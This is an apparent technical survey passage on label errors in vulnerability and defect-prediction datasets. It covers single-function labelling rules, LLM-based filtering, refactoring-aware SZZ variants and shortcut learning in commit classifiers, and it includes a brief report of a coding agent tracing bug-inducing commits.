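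The constructed commit would fail the one-function test because it changes three functions. If an advisory for it mentioned `mean`, the second test would correctly select that function and leave out `clip` and `report`. If the advisory named only `stats.py`, the second test would select none of them.

PrimeVul contains 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions. In samples checked by hand, 86% of the labels from the one-function test and 92% of those from the advisory test were correct. The one-function test does not exclude commits that change a single function but fix no vulnerability.

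Models trained on either dataset did poorly on PrimeVul. Ding and colleagues measured this with F1 scores, which combine precision with recall, the share of vulnerable functions that the detector finds. When they trained StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion parameters, on BigVul, it scored 68.26% on BigVul but 3.09% on PrimeVul. Training on PrimeVul instead raised the PrimeVul score to 18.05%. They also tested the models on pairs of a vulnerable function and its fixed version. The PrimeVul-trained StarCoder2 labelled both versions correctly in 2.3% of pairs and called both safe in 88.3%. Random guessing gets 22.7% of pairs right.

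Cleaner labels are only one of several differences between the two datasets. In the BigVul split, 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions had exact copies in the training data, while PrimeVul has none. PrimeVul also tests on later commits than it trains on, and a smaller share of its functions are vulnerable. The fall from 68% to 3% reflects all of these differences. The rise to 18% probably comes partly from better labels, but also from training and testing on data from the same source. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current detectors.

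### Scoring each change with a language model

An advisory test doesn't work for fixes that have no advisory. To include such fixes in CleanVul, Li and colleagues searched 5.35 million commits from 127,063 GitHub repositories for security keywords and extracted 43,029 changed functions, most of them in Java. In a random sample of 487, only 28.7% of the changes fixed a vulnerability.

Of 136 other commits from the keyword search that were sorted by hand, 41.2% were tests and 38.2% were ordinary bug fixes or new features. Another 14.7% were supporting changes, such as adapting code to a new version of a library, and only 5.1% were refactoring. These shares would not hold for commits taken from advisories, because the keyword search brings in many commits that have nothing to do with security.

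Their cleaning procedure first filters out test code, which it identifies by file and function names. A language model then reads the old and new versions of each remaining function, along with the commit message and the other functions in the commit, and scores from 0 to 4 how clearly the change fixes a vulnerability. The builder chooses a threshold and keeps the functions that score at or above it.

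| Lowest score kept | Vulnerable functions | Correct in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26,518 | 43.1% |
| 3 | 8,198 | 90.6% |
| 4 | 6,368 | 97.3% |

GPT-4 did better when it saw the other functions in the commit and when it answered on a scale instead of yes or no. Against hand-made labels, its F1 score was 82% with the full procedure, 78% without the other functions, and 75% with a yes-or-no answer.

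To reach this accuracy, the model also discards real fixes, a loss the table does not show. If 28.7% of the 43,029 changes were real fixes, the collection held about 12,300 of them. A threshold of 3 keeps about 7,400, or 60%, and a threshold of 4 keeps half. These rough estimates suggest that the model discards thousands of real fixes, presumably the ones whose purpose is hardest to see.

Li and colleagues trained the same small model, GraphCodeBERT, on the data before and after cleaning and tested it on other datasets. The test sets were balanced, so guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 62.1% on SVEN, but only from 52.4% to 54.7% on PrimeVul. They also note that the best model trained on CleanVul beat the best one trained on PrimeVul on the PrimeVul test set, by 58.1% to 57.2%. That margin is too small to be strong evidence, since each figure is the best of six models. The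 comparison before and after cleaning is better evidence, and the gain there varies greatly with the test set.

### Grading the labels

Ouchebara and Dupont object to hard filters of either kind, because a dropped function is lost to every user whatever their purpose. Their dataset, VulSpot, covers vulnerabilities recorded up to October 2026 and attaches a confidence tier to each vulnerable function:

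- **High:** the commit changes only this function, or the CVE description names it.
- **Medium:** the commit changes several files, and this is the only changed function in its file.
- **Low:** the commit changes several functions in the file, and its message names this one.

The rules don't use a language model, so they give the same result each time. An automatic process adds new vulnerabilities to the dataset every month. The C and C++ version has 15,932 vulnerable functions, with 81% in the high tier, 17% in the medium and 3% in the low. A version covering 21 languages has 28,334.

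If a commit changes several functions in a file and neither the CVE description nor the commit message names any of them, VulSpot labels none of them "vulnerable". The constructed commit is an example, because its message, "Fix crash on empty list", does not mention `mean`. Three quarters of the vulnerable C and C++ functions come from the Linux kernel, which has assigned thousands of CVE numbers a year since 2024. Without the kernel, about 4,000 would remain.

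Nobody has yet measured how accurate the tiers are. Ouchebara and Dupont leave a manual audit of each tier and published detector scores to future work, so there are no training results either. The high tier uses nearly the same rules as PrimeVul, so 86% to 92% is a reasonable guess for its accuracy. The medium tier is looser than PrimeVul's advisory test because the CVE description does not have to mention the file.

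### What the one-function rule leaves out

The one-function rule has spread because it is easy to apply and needs no advisory. Shestov, Levichev and colleagues (2024) applied it to Java in *Finetuning Large Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, reasoning that a commit that changes only one function is more likely to contain only the fix. This left 1,334 functions, about half of them vulnerable. *SecVulEval* (2025) uses a milder form, which keeps a function if it is the only one changed in its file or if the CVE or commit message refers to it.

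The published figures allow an estimate of how many correct labels the rule discards. By the strict standard of Chen and colleagues, about 11,400 (60%) of DiverseVul's 18,945 vulnerable functions are labelled correctly. PrimeVul draws on DiverseVul and three other datasets, but its labels are 86% to 92% accurate, which leaves only 6,000 to 6,400 correct ones. Even allowing for duplicates and the small samples, Ding and colleagues must have discarded thousands of correct labels. PrimeVul has 1.02 vulnerable functions per commit, compared with 2.5 in DiverseVul.

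The share of vulnerable functions lost depends on the code. Keeping only VulSpot's high tier would discard about a fifth of its vulnerable C and C++ functions. In the version that covers 21 languages and limits the share of recent kernel code, the high tier holds 45%, so more than half would be discarded. *Defects4C* (2025) shows a larger drop, from 14,488 vulnerability-related commits collected to 249 in the set that changed exactly one function, though other filters may explain part of it.

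The rule also tends to discard different kinds of flaw from those it keeps. Among flaws that span several functions, Ding and colleagues mention race conditions, where the result depends on the order in which parts of a program run, and command injections. A missing bounds check usually fits in one function. A dataset built with the rule is therefore likely to contain too many local flaws, such as missing bounds checks, and too few that span several functions.

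The way these teams measure accuracy hides the bias. Chen and colleagues counted a label as wrong if the flaw spread across several functions, which applied to 10% of the DiverseVul functions they checked. Ding and colleagues used the same standard for PrimeVul. A rule that removes every such flaw therefore raises the measured accuracy, even though those functions were part of real vulnerabilities. If these labels counted as correct, DiverseVul's accuracy would be 70% instead of 60%, and PrimeVul's advantage would shrink.

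Discarding complicated fixes is partly defensible. *SecVulEval* examined vulnerabilities whose fixes took several commits and found that many of these fixes repeated similar changes across files or refactored related functions. Leaving out such repetitions would lose little. However, it discarded only 43 vulnerabilities on this ground, and a fix that takes several commits is not the same as one commit that changes several functions.

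Tests of detectors provide the evidence that the missing flaws are harder to find. *Toward Improved Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detection* tested three well-known detectors on vulnerabilities that span several functions or lines, and required them to flag every part. Risse and colleagues describe the drop in performance as substantial. Some drop was inevitable, because having to find every part is a stricter test than having to find one. A fairer comparison would train one detector on single-function fixes and another on a hand-checked mixture of the same size, then test both on flaws of each kind.

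Ouchebara and Dupont point out that even a commit that changes only one function can be a partial fix, with the rest in another commit. The "safe" version is then still vulnerable, and a detector trained on the pair learns from one wrong label. Such pairs matter for testing as well as training. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026), for example, compares detection systems on PrimeVul's 5,480 pairs.

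## How refactoring misleads the search for the commit that caused a bug

Unlike a vulnerability detector, which checks code already in a project, a just-in-time defect predictor checks each commit when a developer submits it and estimates how likely the commit is to cause a bug. A team can then review the risky commits while their authors still remember the work. To train a predictor, researchers need past commits labelled "bug-inducing" or "clean". A fix shows that a bug existed, but researchers still have to find the earlier commit that introduced it.

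### Tracing a fix back to its cause

Most researchers leave that work to SZZ, an algorithm that Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published in 2005 and that bears their initials. Fan, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of changes mislabeled by SZZ on just-in-time defect prediction*, describe it in four steps:

1. Find the bug-fixing commits by looking for the numbers of bug reports in commit messages.
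2. Take the lines that each fix removed or modified, and treat them as the faulty ones.
3. Trace each of these lines back with a command such as `git blame`, which gives the last commit that changed it.
4. Discard any commit made after somebody reported the bug, and label the rest bug-inducing.

In one example from the messaging program ActiveMQ, a method declared a parameter of the wrong type. The fix changed that one line, and SZZ traced it to the commit in which it was written. Commits that SZZ never identifies as the source of a bug count as clean.

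SZZ assumes that the fix changed the faulty line and that the last commit to touch this line made it faulty. The constructed commit breaks the first assumption because its fix adds a guard. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023), a study of the Linux kernel, points out that SZZ cannot trace added lines. SZZ would instead trace the tidied lines and label the earlier commits that wrote them as bug-inducing. *ReDef* (2025) cites an earlier study in which only about half of the commits that SZZ labelled bug-inducing were.

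### When the last edit was a rename

Suppose `clip` should drop values equal to the limit, but its first author wrote `<=` where `<` was needed. Nobody notices. Then comes the constructed commit, "Fix crash on empty list", which renames `tmp` to `kept` on that line. A year later, a developer repairs the comparison:

```diff
-    kept = [v for v in values if v <= limit]
+    kept = [v for v in values if v < limit]
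```

`git blame` correctly reports that "Fix crash on empty list" was the last commit to change the old line. SZZ therefore labels that commit bug-inducing, although its renaming did not change the comparison. The commit that introduced the wrong comparison is also mislabeled, as clean, unless SZZ traces another fix back to it.

Moving code also misleads the search. *Refactoring ≠ Bug-Inducing* (Niu, Shao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the Ant Ivy project, where a developer had moved a faulty line unchanged from another file. Tracing the line's history stops at the commit that moved it, so the search misses the earlier commit that introduced it.

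Later versions of SZZ already skip changes to comments and whitespace, as well as merges and copies between branches. A refactoring is harder to recognise because it changes the code itself.

### Detecting a refactoring

Git compares text, so it treats a renaming like any other edit. RefDiff and RefactoringMiner, the tools behind the refactoring-aware versions of SZZ, instead parse the program before and after a commit into trees, in which classes contain methods and methods contain statements. They pair the parts that match and apply rules to the rest. If a method disappears and one with nearly the same body appears, the tool reports a renamed method when both are in the same class and a moved method when they are in different classes. In a Java version of `clip`, the statements would match except that `kept` replaces `tmp` throughout, which indicates a renamed variable.

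The tools differ in which refactorings they detect. RefDiff detected 13 types when researchers first combined it with SZZ, and it could miss a renamed variable like the one in `clip`. *An Empirical Study on Refactoring-Inducing Pull Requests* (2021) reports that RefactoringMiner 2.0 supports over 40 types, including variable renames. The version that Niu and colleagues used detects more than 90.

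The refactorings that the tools report are nearly always real. Fan and colleagues checked 1,000 commits in which RefDiff had found a refactoring and agreed with it on 98.1%. RefactoringMiner's developers put its precision at 99.6% and its recall at 94%. Mixed commits may be slightly harder. *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Change Granularity in Refactoring Detection* (2026) merged neighbouring commits in one project, then checked 55 refactorings that RefactoringMiner reported and found that two were false.

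These figures measure whether a refactoring took place. They do not show whether a refactored line also contains another change, which matters more for SZZ.

### Looking past the refactoring

*The Impact of Refactoring Changes on the SZZ Algorithm* (Campos Neto, Alencar da Costa and Kulesza, 2018) introduced RA-SZZ, the first refactoring-aware version of SZZ. RA-SZZ uses RefDiff's output both before and during tracing. It first drops the lines of the fix that belong to a refactoring. Then, when tracing reaches a refactoring, it tries to recover the line's earlier form or the file's earlier path and continues from there.

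One trace in HBase, a database, began at the declaration of a class called `Store`. The previous version of SZZ stopped at the commit that had renamed the class from `HStore`. RA-SZZ traced the line back through another 96 revisions to a commit that moved the class, then through 16 more to the commit it identified as the cause. The longer trace may not be better, because the line only declares a class and may never have contained the bug.

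Across ten Apache projects, refactorings accounted for 19.9% of the lines that fixes removed or modified, and 6.5% of the lines that the previous version of SZZ blamed. RA-SZZ blamed 20.8% fewer lines, 371,320 instead of 468,840. Campos Neto and colleagues call the difference false positives, but they assumed that the version with more filters was more accurate, and they had no independent record of which commits caused the bugs.

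RA-SZZ often detected a refactoring but could not trace the line's history any further back. It succeeded for only 41% of the 12,333 refactored lines it encountered. In a sample of 365 of the others, 52% had no earlier version to trace, for example because the refactoring had added a parameter. The remaining 48% should have been traceable, but several refactorings had affected the same line, or the developer had also made a small equivalent change, such as using a different style of loop. The paper's abstract reports this second group as 47.95% of "the analyzed bug-introducing changes", but the percentage is of the sampled lines that RA-SZZ had failed to trace, not of all the changes it identified as bug-introducing.

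### Sorting the lines of a commit

Niu and colleagues identify two kinds of line that refactoring detectors handle badly. One is a line that changed only because of a refactoring elsewhere. If a programmer renames the function `mean` to `average`, every line that calls it must change too. The detector reports the renamed function but not the changed calls, so SZZ may trace a bug on one of those lines to the renaming commit, which only updated the function's name there.

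A programmer may also refactor and edit the same line. Suppose a commit renames `tmp` and, on the same line, changes a correct `<` to `<=`. A refactoring detector would report the renamed variable, and a version of SZZ that skips refactored lines would then miss the change that caused the bug.

Their tool, CAT (for "code change tactics"), starts from `git diff` and RefactoringMiner's output. It finds the statements that use a renamed, added or removed name and marks them as propagated, meaning that the refactoring forced them to change. It pairs old lines with new ones, using RefactoringMiner's hints where there are any and otherwise requiring a text similarity above 80%. Then it compares each pair token by token and counts any difference that the refactoring does not explain as an edit.

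Each line ends up in one of nine categories:

- added or deleted outright, with no counterpart in the other version
- moved without any change
- refactored
- propagated
- edited
- one of four mixtures: refactored and propagated, refactored and edited, propagated and edited, or all three

The same nine apply to both added and deleted lines, for 18 in total. CAT treats a line as harmless only if it is moved, refactored, propagated, or refactored and propagated. A line with any kind of edit does not count as harmless.

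The trace then starts with `git blame`, which returns the commit that last changed a faulty line. If CAT puts that change in one of the four harmless categories, the researchers find the line's old version in the same commit and run `git blame` on that. They repeat this until they reach a change that is more than refactoring, and label its commit bug-inducing. For the comparison in `clip`, the trace would pass over the renaming and stop at the commit that introduced `<=`.

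Niu and colleagues applied CAT to JIT-Defects4J, a dataset of 27,319 commits from 21 Java projects. Of these commits, 41.3% contain at least one refactoring. Refactoring affects 10.8% of the modified lines, counting only added lines and excluding 327 very large commits.

| Category of added line | Share |
|---|---|
| Added outright | 78.1% |
| Edited only | 11.1% |
| Refactored or moved only | 8.7% |
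| Propagated, with or without refactoring | 0.7% |
| Refactoring or propagation mixed with an edit | 1.4% |

The paper also reports propagated lines as 8.3%, and mixed lines as 15.8%, of the number of purely refactored lines. The two kinds that detectors handle badly make up only about 2% of added lines.

### Correcting the labels

JIT-Defects4J uses lines that Herbold and colleagues labelled by hand, so most of the clean-up inside the fixes has already been filtered out. But its creators traced the repaired lines with plain `git blame`, which stops at the last commit that changed a line, even if that commit only refactored it. Niu and colleagues corrected the tracing.

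Of the 12,594 bug-inducing lines, 1,676 (13.3%) were only refactored or propagated, although the abstract gives 13.7%. Following those lines further back cleared 145 commits of causing a bug and implicated 210 others. The dataset excludes commits that change more than 10,000 lines, which removed 35 of the 210, so 320 commits changed label.

Much of the correction may come from following ordinary renames and moves, which RA-SZZ is already designed to do. The original labels came from plain `git blame`, so the comparison does not show how much the new categories for propagated and mixed lines contribute.

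Two of the researchers also classified 180 lines by hand, 20 from each category, and CAT was right on up to 95% of them. They also reviewed the relabelled lines and found that CAT fails when a programmer splits one line into two. These checks cover only the category of each line, so they do not establish that the commit at the end of a trace introduced the bug.

### What happened to six predictors

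Niu and colleagues trained and tested six existing predictors on the original labels and again on the corrected ones. Deeper and JIT-DIL use 14 standard measurements of a commit, including its size, the number of files it touches and its author's experience. LApredict uses only the number of added lines. DeepJIT reads the commit message and the code. JITLine and JIT-Fine combine the measurements with the text of the change, and the researchers ran the two parts of each model separately.

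The table shows F1 scores in per cent. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which the predictors also received information about refactoring.

| Predictor | Original labels | Corrected labels | Corrected labels and refactoring information |
|---|---|---|---|
| LApredict | 5.9 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| Deeper | 24.6 | 23.7 | 24.4 |
| JIT-DIL | 27.2 | 26.1 | 28.3 |
| DeepJIT | 23.0 | 23.1 | 23.4 |
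| JITLine, measurements | 14.7 | 15.4 | 20.4 |
| JITLine, text | 24.6 | 29.2 | 29.6 |
| JIT-Fine, measurements | 23.0 | 24.2 | 28.3 |
| JIT-Fine, text | 19.3 | 26.5 | 28.9 |

Niu and colleagues report that correcting the labels made no significant difference to LApredict, Deeper, JIT-DIL or DeepJIT, but they report no statistical test. JITLine and JIT-Fine improved, mainly in their text-processing halves. Their F1 scores rose by 4.6 and 7.2 points, which the abstract gives as relative gains of 18.6% and 37.3%.

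It makes sense that the measurements are less sensitive to the changed labels. The 320 changed labels are 1.2% of the dataset, and a model given only a commit's size and number of files cannot distinguish a renamed line from a rewritten one. A model given the text can learn from a wrong label that a renamed line is suspicious. Even so, precision rose from 14.9% to 20.6% and recall fell from 49.9% to 29.4% for the half of JIT-Fine that uses measurements.

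Reading code is not enough to make a predictor sensitive to better labels, since DeepJIT reads code and its results barely changed. Niu and colleagues think DeepJIT's precision may be low because it uses only ten lines of code, which leaves out much of a large commit. This missing code could also hide the effect of better labels.

JIT-Fine's text half improved most after the labels were corrected. A reviewer who read a fifth of the code in the order it suggested would find 36.4% of the faulty lines with the original labels and 63.5% with the corrected ones. The low starting figure may reflect one bad training run as much as bad labels, because all the other predictors scored above 60% with either set of labels.

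The test labels also changed along with the training labels, so a higher score can mean either that a predictor learned more or that the new test set suits it better. Fan and colleagues avoided this problem in an earlier study of 126,526 commits from ten Apache projects. They trained predictors on labels from four versions of SZZ and scored all of them on one test set labelled by RA-SZZ. Depending on the project, RA-SZZ gave a different label to 9% to 31% of the commits that the version without refactoring awareness labelled as bug-inducing, but training on that version's labels did not significantly reduce performance.

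Labels from the original SZZ algorithm did more harm. They increased developers' wasted inspection effort by 9% to 10%, because the algorithm tends to flag large commits, which take longer to read. The predictors in this study used only measurements, so the study supports the view that measurement-based models tolerate this noise, but it doesn't show whether models that read code do too. Testing that would require training such models on each set of labels and evaluating both versions on the corrected set.

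### Giving the predictor refactoring information

In the separate experiment, Niu and colleagues kept the corrected labels and changed the predictors' input. They added 66 counts of moved, refactored, propagated and otherwise changed lines, methods and classes to the 14 standard measurements. For text-based predictors, they put new and edited lines first and pure refactoring last, so that a limit on input length would cut off the refactoring. They also labelled any commit that contained only refactoring or propagation "clean" before it reached the predictor.

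Now the measurement-based models gained most. The F1 score rose by a further 5 points for the measurement half of JITLine and by about 4 for that of JIT-Fine, while DeepJIT and the text half of JITLine each gained less than half a point. Only LApredict got worse. The measurement-based models probably gained more because their measurements had contained no information about refactoring until then, whereas the text already did.

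Part of this gain is circular because CAT made the test labels. Its trace never stops at a purely refactored line, so a commit made up entirely of such lines should not be labeled "bug-inducing" in the corrected data. The rule that marks these commits clean in advance is therefore correct almost by construction on this data, but it would sometimes be wrong on labels from another source.

### Refactorings that cause bugs

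Niu and colleagues claim that refactoring is safe provided the developer does it correctly, which only a check on the program's behaviour can show. Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, describe a commit in a project called snake whose author simplified an `if` condition and lost an `else` branch. Hesamolhokama, Beyrami Aghbash and colleagues (2026), in *KG-Commit*, describe a commit that only moves a Java file to another package. CAT would classify every moved line as harmless, but the build fails because another file still imports the moved file from the old package.

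How often this happens is less clear. Campos Neto and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of refactoring attempts were defective. *On the Relationship between Refactoring Actions and Bugs* (2020) confirms an earlier statistical link between some refactorings and later bugs across 103 systems. But the researchers also read commits by hand, which partly "demystifies" the role of the refactoring. One possible explanation is that the same commits contained other changes.

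A refactoring filter can cause many errors even if few refactorings are faulty, because it also removes lines that would have led to the right commit. Rosa and colleagues made it possible to measure this effect by collecting 1,930 fixes whose commit messages identified the commit that introduced the bug. In *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) ran several versions of SZZ on 79 of the Java fixes. RA-SZZ had an F1 score of 0.329, compared with 0.340 for the version it extends and 0.392 for the basic algorithm.

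Compared with the version it extends, RA-SZZ gave 22 fewer wrong answers and 6 fewer right ones. Deleting 28 answers at random would have removed about seven right ones, so on these bugs the filter did hardly better than chance. The sample is small, and developers may name the cause only for certain kinds of bug. The test also used an implementation by Rosa and colleagues, who list refactoring only among the filters applied to the fix. If that implementation doesn't trace past earlier refactorings, the test omits the half of RA-SZZ that Niu and colleagues improved.

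Kondo and colleagues got much better results by using a coding agent instead of starting from the changed lines. They gave the agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5, the repository and the fix, and asked which commit had introduced the bug. They had removed the answer from the fix's commit message. In 80% of runs, the agent first searched the project's history and then read the commits that looked relevant. `git blame` made up 1.3% of its Git commands.

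The agent's F1 score was 0.771. The researchers examined the 22 cases in which it disagreed with the developers in at least one run. They found that the developers had named the wrong commit in 7 and that 9 were ambiguous. On 67 cases with corrected or undisputed answers, the agent's F1 score was 0.938. These repositories are public, so the model may have seen some of the original messages in training.

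An agent that reads what a commit did doesn't need a rule that refactoring is harmless. It can skip a renaming that preserved behaviour and flag one that broke a caller. Each run cost about 17 cents, so tracing all 3,498 bug-fixing commits in Herbold and colleagues' dataset would cost about $600.

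## Shortcuts that classifiers learn from commit data

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature that a classifier relies on even though its correlation with the label does not hold outside the dataset. Commits contain many potential shortcuts, including names, formatting and the wording of messages.

### How a rename becomes a clue

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 correctly labelled commits, 1,000 of them bug fixes. The programmers often tidy names while fixing bugs, so 40% of the fixes contain a rename, compared with 10% of the other commits.

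| | With a rename | Without | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Other commits | 900 | 8,100 | 9,000 |
| All commits | 1,300 | 8,700 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,300 commits with a rename, 400 (31%) are fixes, compared with 10% of all commits. Commits with a rename are therefore about three times as likely as the average commit to be fixes, even though none of the renames repaired anything.

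Suppose programmers on another project rename something in 20% of all commits, whether or not they are fixing a bug. If 10% of the project's commits are fixes, then 10% of the commits with a rename are fixes too, so a classifier that flags every rename would do no better than one that flags commits at random. Testing on held-out commits from the original projects would not reveal this problem, because renames and fixes are still linked in those commits.

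Random label errors, by contrast, weaken an existing link between renames and the "fix" label but don't create one. If an annotator flipped one label in ten in the original dataset, regardless of renames, the share of commits labelled "fix" would rise from 31% to 35% among those with a rename and from 7% to 16% among those without. In the project where renames are unrelated to fixes, the same errors would produce 18% in both groups. Random errors average out with more data, whereas more commits from the same projects only make a classifier rely on renames more confidently.

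Wrong labels can create a shortcut if they depend on the feature, as with the "faulty" label on `clip`. If many functions get their labels this way, renamed variables will predict the label "faulty" even if programmers tidy names no more often in fixes than in other commits.

### High scores from simple models

One way to look for shortcuts is to train a model that cannot do the task properly and see how well it scores. Risse and colleagues trained a classifier made of many small decision trees using only how often each word occurs in a function. Without word order, the classifier could not tell whether a check comes before or after the operation it protects. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop.

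The table compares its F1 scores with the best published ones. The last column, calculated from the share of vulnerable functions in each dataset, shows what a detector would score by calling every function vulnerable.

| Dataset | Best published model | Word counts only | Every function "vulnerable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Devign | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| DiverseVul | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

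BigVul gives the clearest evidence of a shortcut, since a classifier that uses only word counts scores close to the best model. F1 is a poor measure on Devign, where nearly half the functions are labelled vulnerable and flagging every function as vulnerable gets a higher F1 than the word-count classifier. Accuracy is more informative there. The word-count classifier reaches 63% and the best model 68%, while calling every function safe gets 52%. On DiverseVul, the word-count classifier scores close to zero, so the best model must use something else, which could be another shortcut.

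Risse and colleagues say they have not proved that the best detectors rely on such cues, but their experiment shows that a high score on BigVul or Devign does not require understanding the code. Their audit also found that detectors need code from outside the function, which makes the high scores harder to explain without such cues.

In 2021, Zeng and colleagues introduced LApredict, which predicts bug-inducing commits by rating a commit as riskier the more lines it adds. According to *Bridging Expert Knowledge with Deep Learning Techniques for Just-In-Time Defect Prediction* (2024), it outperformed the other existing predictors. *Feature Sets in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (2022) compared DeepJIT, which uses the commit message and code, with models that use only measurements of a commit. Across six projects, DeepJIT did worse on every measure except the share of defects a reviewer would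 find by inspecting a fifth of the lines. LApredict is still a common baseline, and *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction* (2025) uses it as one of three standard predictors.

Counting added lines is only partly a shortcut, because a larger commit has more room for mistakes. But SZZ can trace a later fix to any added line, so the labelling method is also more likely to mark large commits as bug-introducing. The result does not hold in every experiment. In the one by Niu and colleagues, LApredict had the lowest F1 score of all the predictors, about 6%.

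### When the message gives the label away

Researchers can test separately what a model learns from commit messages and what it learns from diffs. For *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection*, Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues (2026) merged 20 datasets containing more than 180,000 commits and trained 270 models, with 125 million to 80 billion parameters, to decide whether a commit fixes a vulnerability. A reliable detector would be useful because advisories typically appear 25 days after the patch, and some fixes never get one.

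The comparison of inputs used 88,687 C and C++ commits, 32% of them labelled as security fixes. The models trained were CodeBERT, a small language model for code, and a simple model based on word frequencies. "Code only" means the diff without comments.

| Input | Word frequencies, projects mixed | CodeBERT, projects mixed | Word frequencies, projects apart | CodeBERT, projects apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
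| Whole commit | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Message only | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Code only | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

When projects are mixed, CodeBERT identifies security fixes with an F1 score of 0.86 from the commit message alone and 0.88 when it also has the code. From the code alone it scores 0.64, barely better than a classifier based on word frequencies. Labeling every commit a security fix would score about 0.48.

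Several of the 20 datasets were built by searching commit messages for security keywords or CVE numbers, so a model trained on the messages can score well by learning the search terms. A model that does this would fail on silent security patches, whose authors leave those terms out. Using messages is still reasonable, because a message such as "fix buffer overflow" is real evidence about a commit.

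In an audit of the labels, two security experts independently judged 200 of the commits, and a third settled their 11 disagreements. Under the strict definition, a security fix must contain a security-relevant change and prevent something an attacker could plausibly exploit. The looser definition requires only the security-relevant change.

| Label | Share of commits | Correct, strict | Correct, looser |
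|---|---|---|---|
| Not a security fix | 67.6% | 92.4% | – |
| Security fix with a CVE number | 13.0% | 91.1% | – |
| Security fix without one | 19.5% | 28.8% | 66.7% |

Because of these labelling errors, a detector that flagged every real security fix and nothing else would have an F1 score on this data of only about 0.63 by the strict definition and 0.80 by the looser one. These figures are rough because the samples are small, but CodeBERT scored 0.88 on whole commits, which almost certainly requires reproducing some of the wrong labels. Loose and colleagues likewise conclude that the strong results of message-based models partly reflect the labelling process.

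### Keeping projects apart

When researchers split commits at random, most projects appear in both the training and the test data. In the collection of 88,687 commits, 35 of the 1,341 projects supply three quarters of the commits, and the share of security fixes varies widely between projects. A model that recognises a project from its function names or coding style can therefore predict a commit's label from that project's usual rate of fixes. The project's identity is then a shortcut, like the rename in the constructed example.

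A group-stratified split removes this advantage by keeping all commits from related projects, including forks, on the same side of the split. Across the models that Loose and colleagues compared this way, code-only scores fell by 16% to 28%. CodeBERT's fell from 0.64 to 0.53. The word-frequency model dropped to 0.47, no better than calling every commit a fix, so its apparent success had depended on project-specific vocabulary.

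The split does not expose every shortcut. Scores from commit messages fell less than scores from code, from 0.86 to 0.77 for CodeBERT, and remained far higher. Dataset builders searched for the same keywords in every project, so a model that has learned those keywords can use them on projects outside its training data.

Training on older commits and testing on newer ones lowered the scores further, to 0.43 for CodeBERT on code alone. To test whether this drop reflected changes in vulnerabilities over time, Loose and colleagues moved a fixed-size window through the history and trained a new model at each position. F1 fell from 0.62 to 0.29 as the window moved later. Over the same period, more of the test commits came from projects missing from the training data, and fewer were labelled as fixes, so most of the decline probably comes from changes in which projects the datasets cover.

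### Testing both sides of a patch

The versions of a function before and after a security patch share a project, a style and most of their names. A detector that relies on those features will give both versions the same answer. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse and Böhme, 2023) tested this on about 13,100 pairs, each made of a vulnerable function from Devign and its patched version. Six models that were 63% to 69% accurate on Devign's ordinary test were 29% to 53% accurate on the pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

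An accuracy below 50% is odd because a model that gives both versions in a pair the same answer is right about one of them and scores exactly 50%. To score lower, it has to get more pairs backwards than right. CodeBERT scored 29%, which means that the reversed pairs outnumbered the correct ones by 41% of all pairs. It was responding to something in the patches, but in the wrong direction. One possible reason is that patches add checks and error handling, which may resemble code in functions labelled vulnerable.

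Wrong labels explain part of the failure. If a function never had a flaw, the right answer for both versions is "safe", and the test counts one of those answers as wrong. Risse and colleagues later found that only 47% of Devign's "vulnerable" labels are correct. At that rate, a perfect detector would score about 74% on the pairs, and the best of the six models scored far below that.

Risse and Böhme also edited the test functions in ways that do not change what the code does. Renaming a function or its parameters lowered accuracy by about one percentage point or less. Reordering the parameters lowered it by between 2 and 11 points, and pasting in code from the training set as a comment had about the same effect. Function and parameter names were therefore not the main shortcut for these models. The experiment did not rename local variables such as `tmp`.

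Lu, Rostami Mazrae and Lagaisse (2026) report more recent results in *PatchCon*, using 4,314 pairs from the Linux kernel. They compared ordinary detectors with their own model, also called PatchCon, which learns to separate the two versions by training directly on the pairs. The last row shows the result of tossing a coin for each function.

| Detector | Both right | Both "vulnerable" | Both "safe" | Reversed |
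|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CodeBERT | 4.9% | 87.5% | 6.3% | 1.4% |
| PatchCon | 32.6% | 28.2% | 27.1% | 12.0% |
| Coin tosses | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

UniXcoder, another small code model, called nearly every function vulnerable and still had an F1 score of 0.67. The share of pairs that a detector gets right can also mislead by itself, because it doesn't show how many pairs the detector reverses by calling the fixed version vulnerable and the vulnerable version safe. Coin flips reverse as many pairs as they get right. CodeBERT gets far fewer pairs right than coin flips do, but it reverses even fewer. The share of pairs a detector gets right minus the share it reverses measures how well it tells the versions apart. This difference is 0 for coin flips, about 3 percentage points for CodeBERT and 21 for PatchCon.

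Lu and colleagues split the data by pair rather than by vulnerability, so functions repaired for the same CVE can appear in both training and test data. They report that PatchCon still outperformed the other models they trained when tested on pairs from CVEs absent from its training data.

A test on pairs also depends on correct labels. If a pair is mislabelled, like the two versions of `clip`, a detector would get credit for recognising a rename.

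### Right answers based on the wrong lines

A detector can flag a vulnerable function correctly while relying on lines that have nothing to do with the flaw. In *UNTRUSTVUL*, Nguyen Tung, Du and colleagues (2025) examined about 115,000 correct "vulnerable" predictions by four detectors. For each prediction, they compared the lines that contributed most to it with the lines known to be vulnerable. They divided the number of lines the two sets shared by the total number of distinct lines in them, and called the prediction untrustworthy if the result was 0.5 or less. Depending on the detector and dataset, 64% to 93% of the predictions were untrustworthy.

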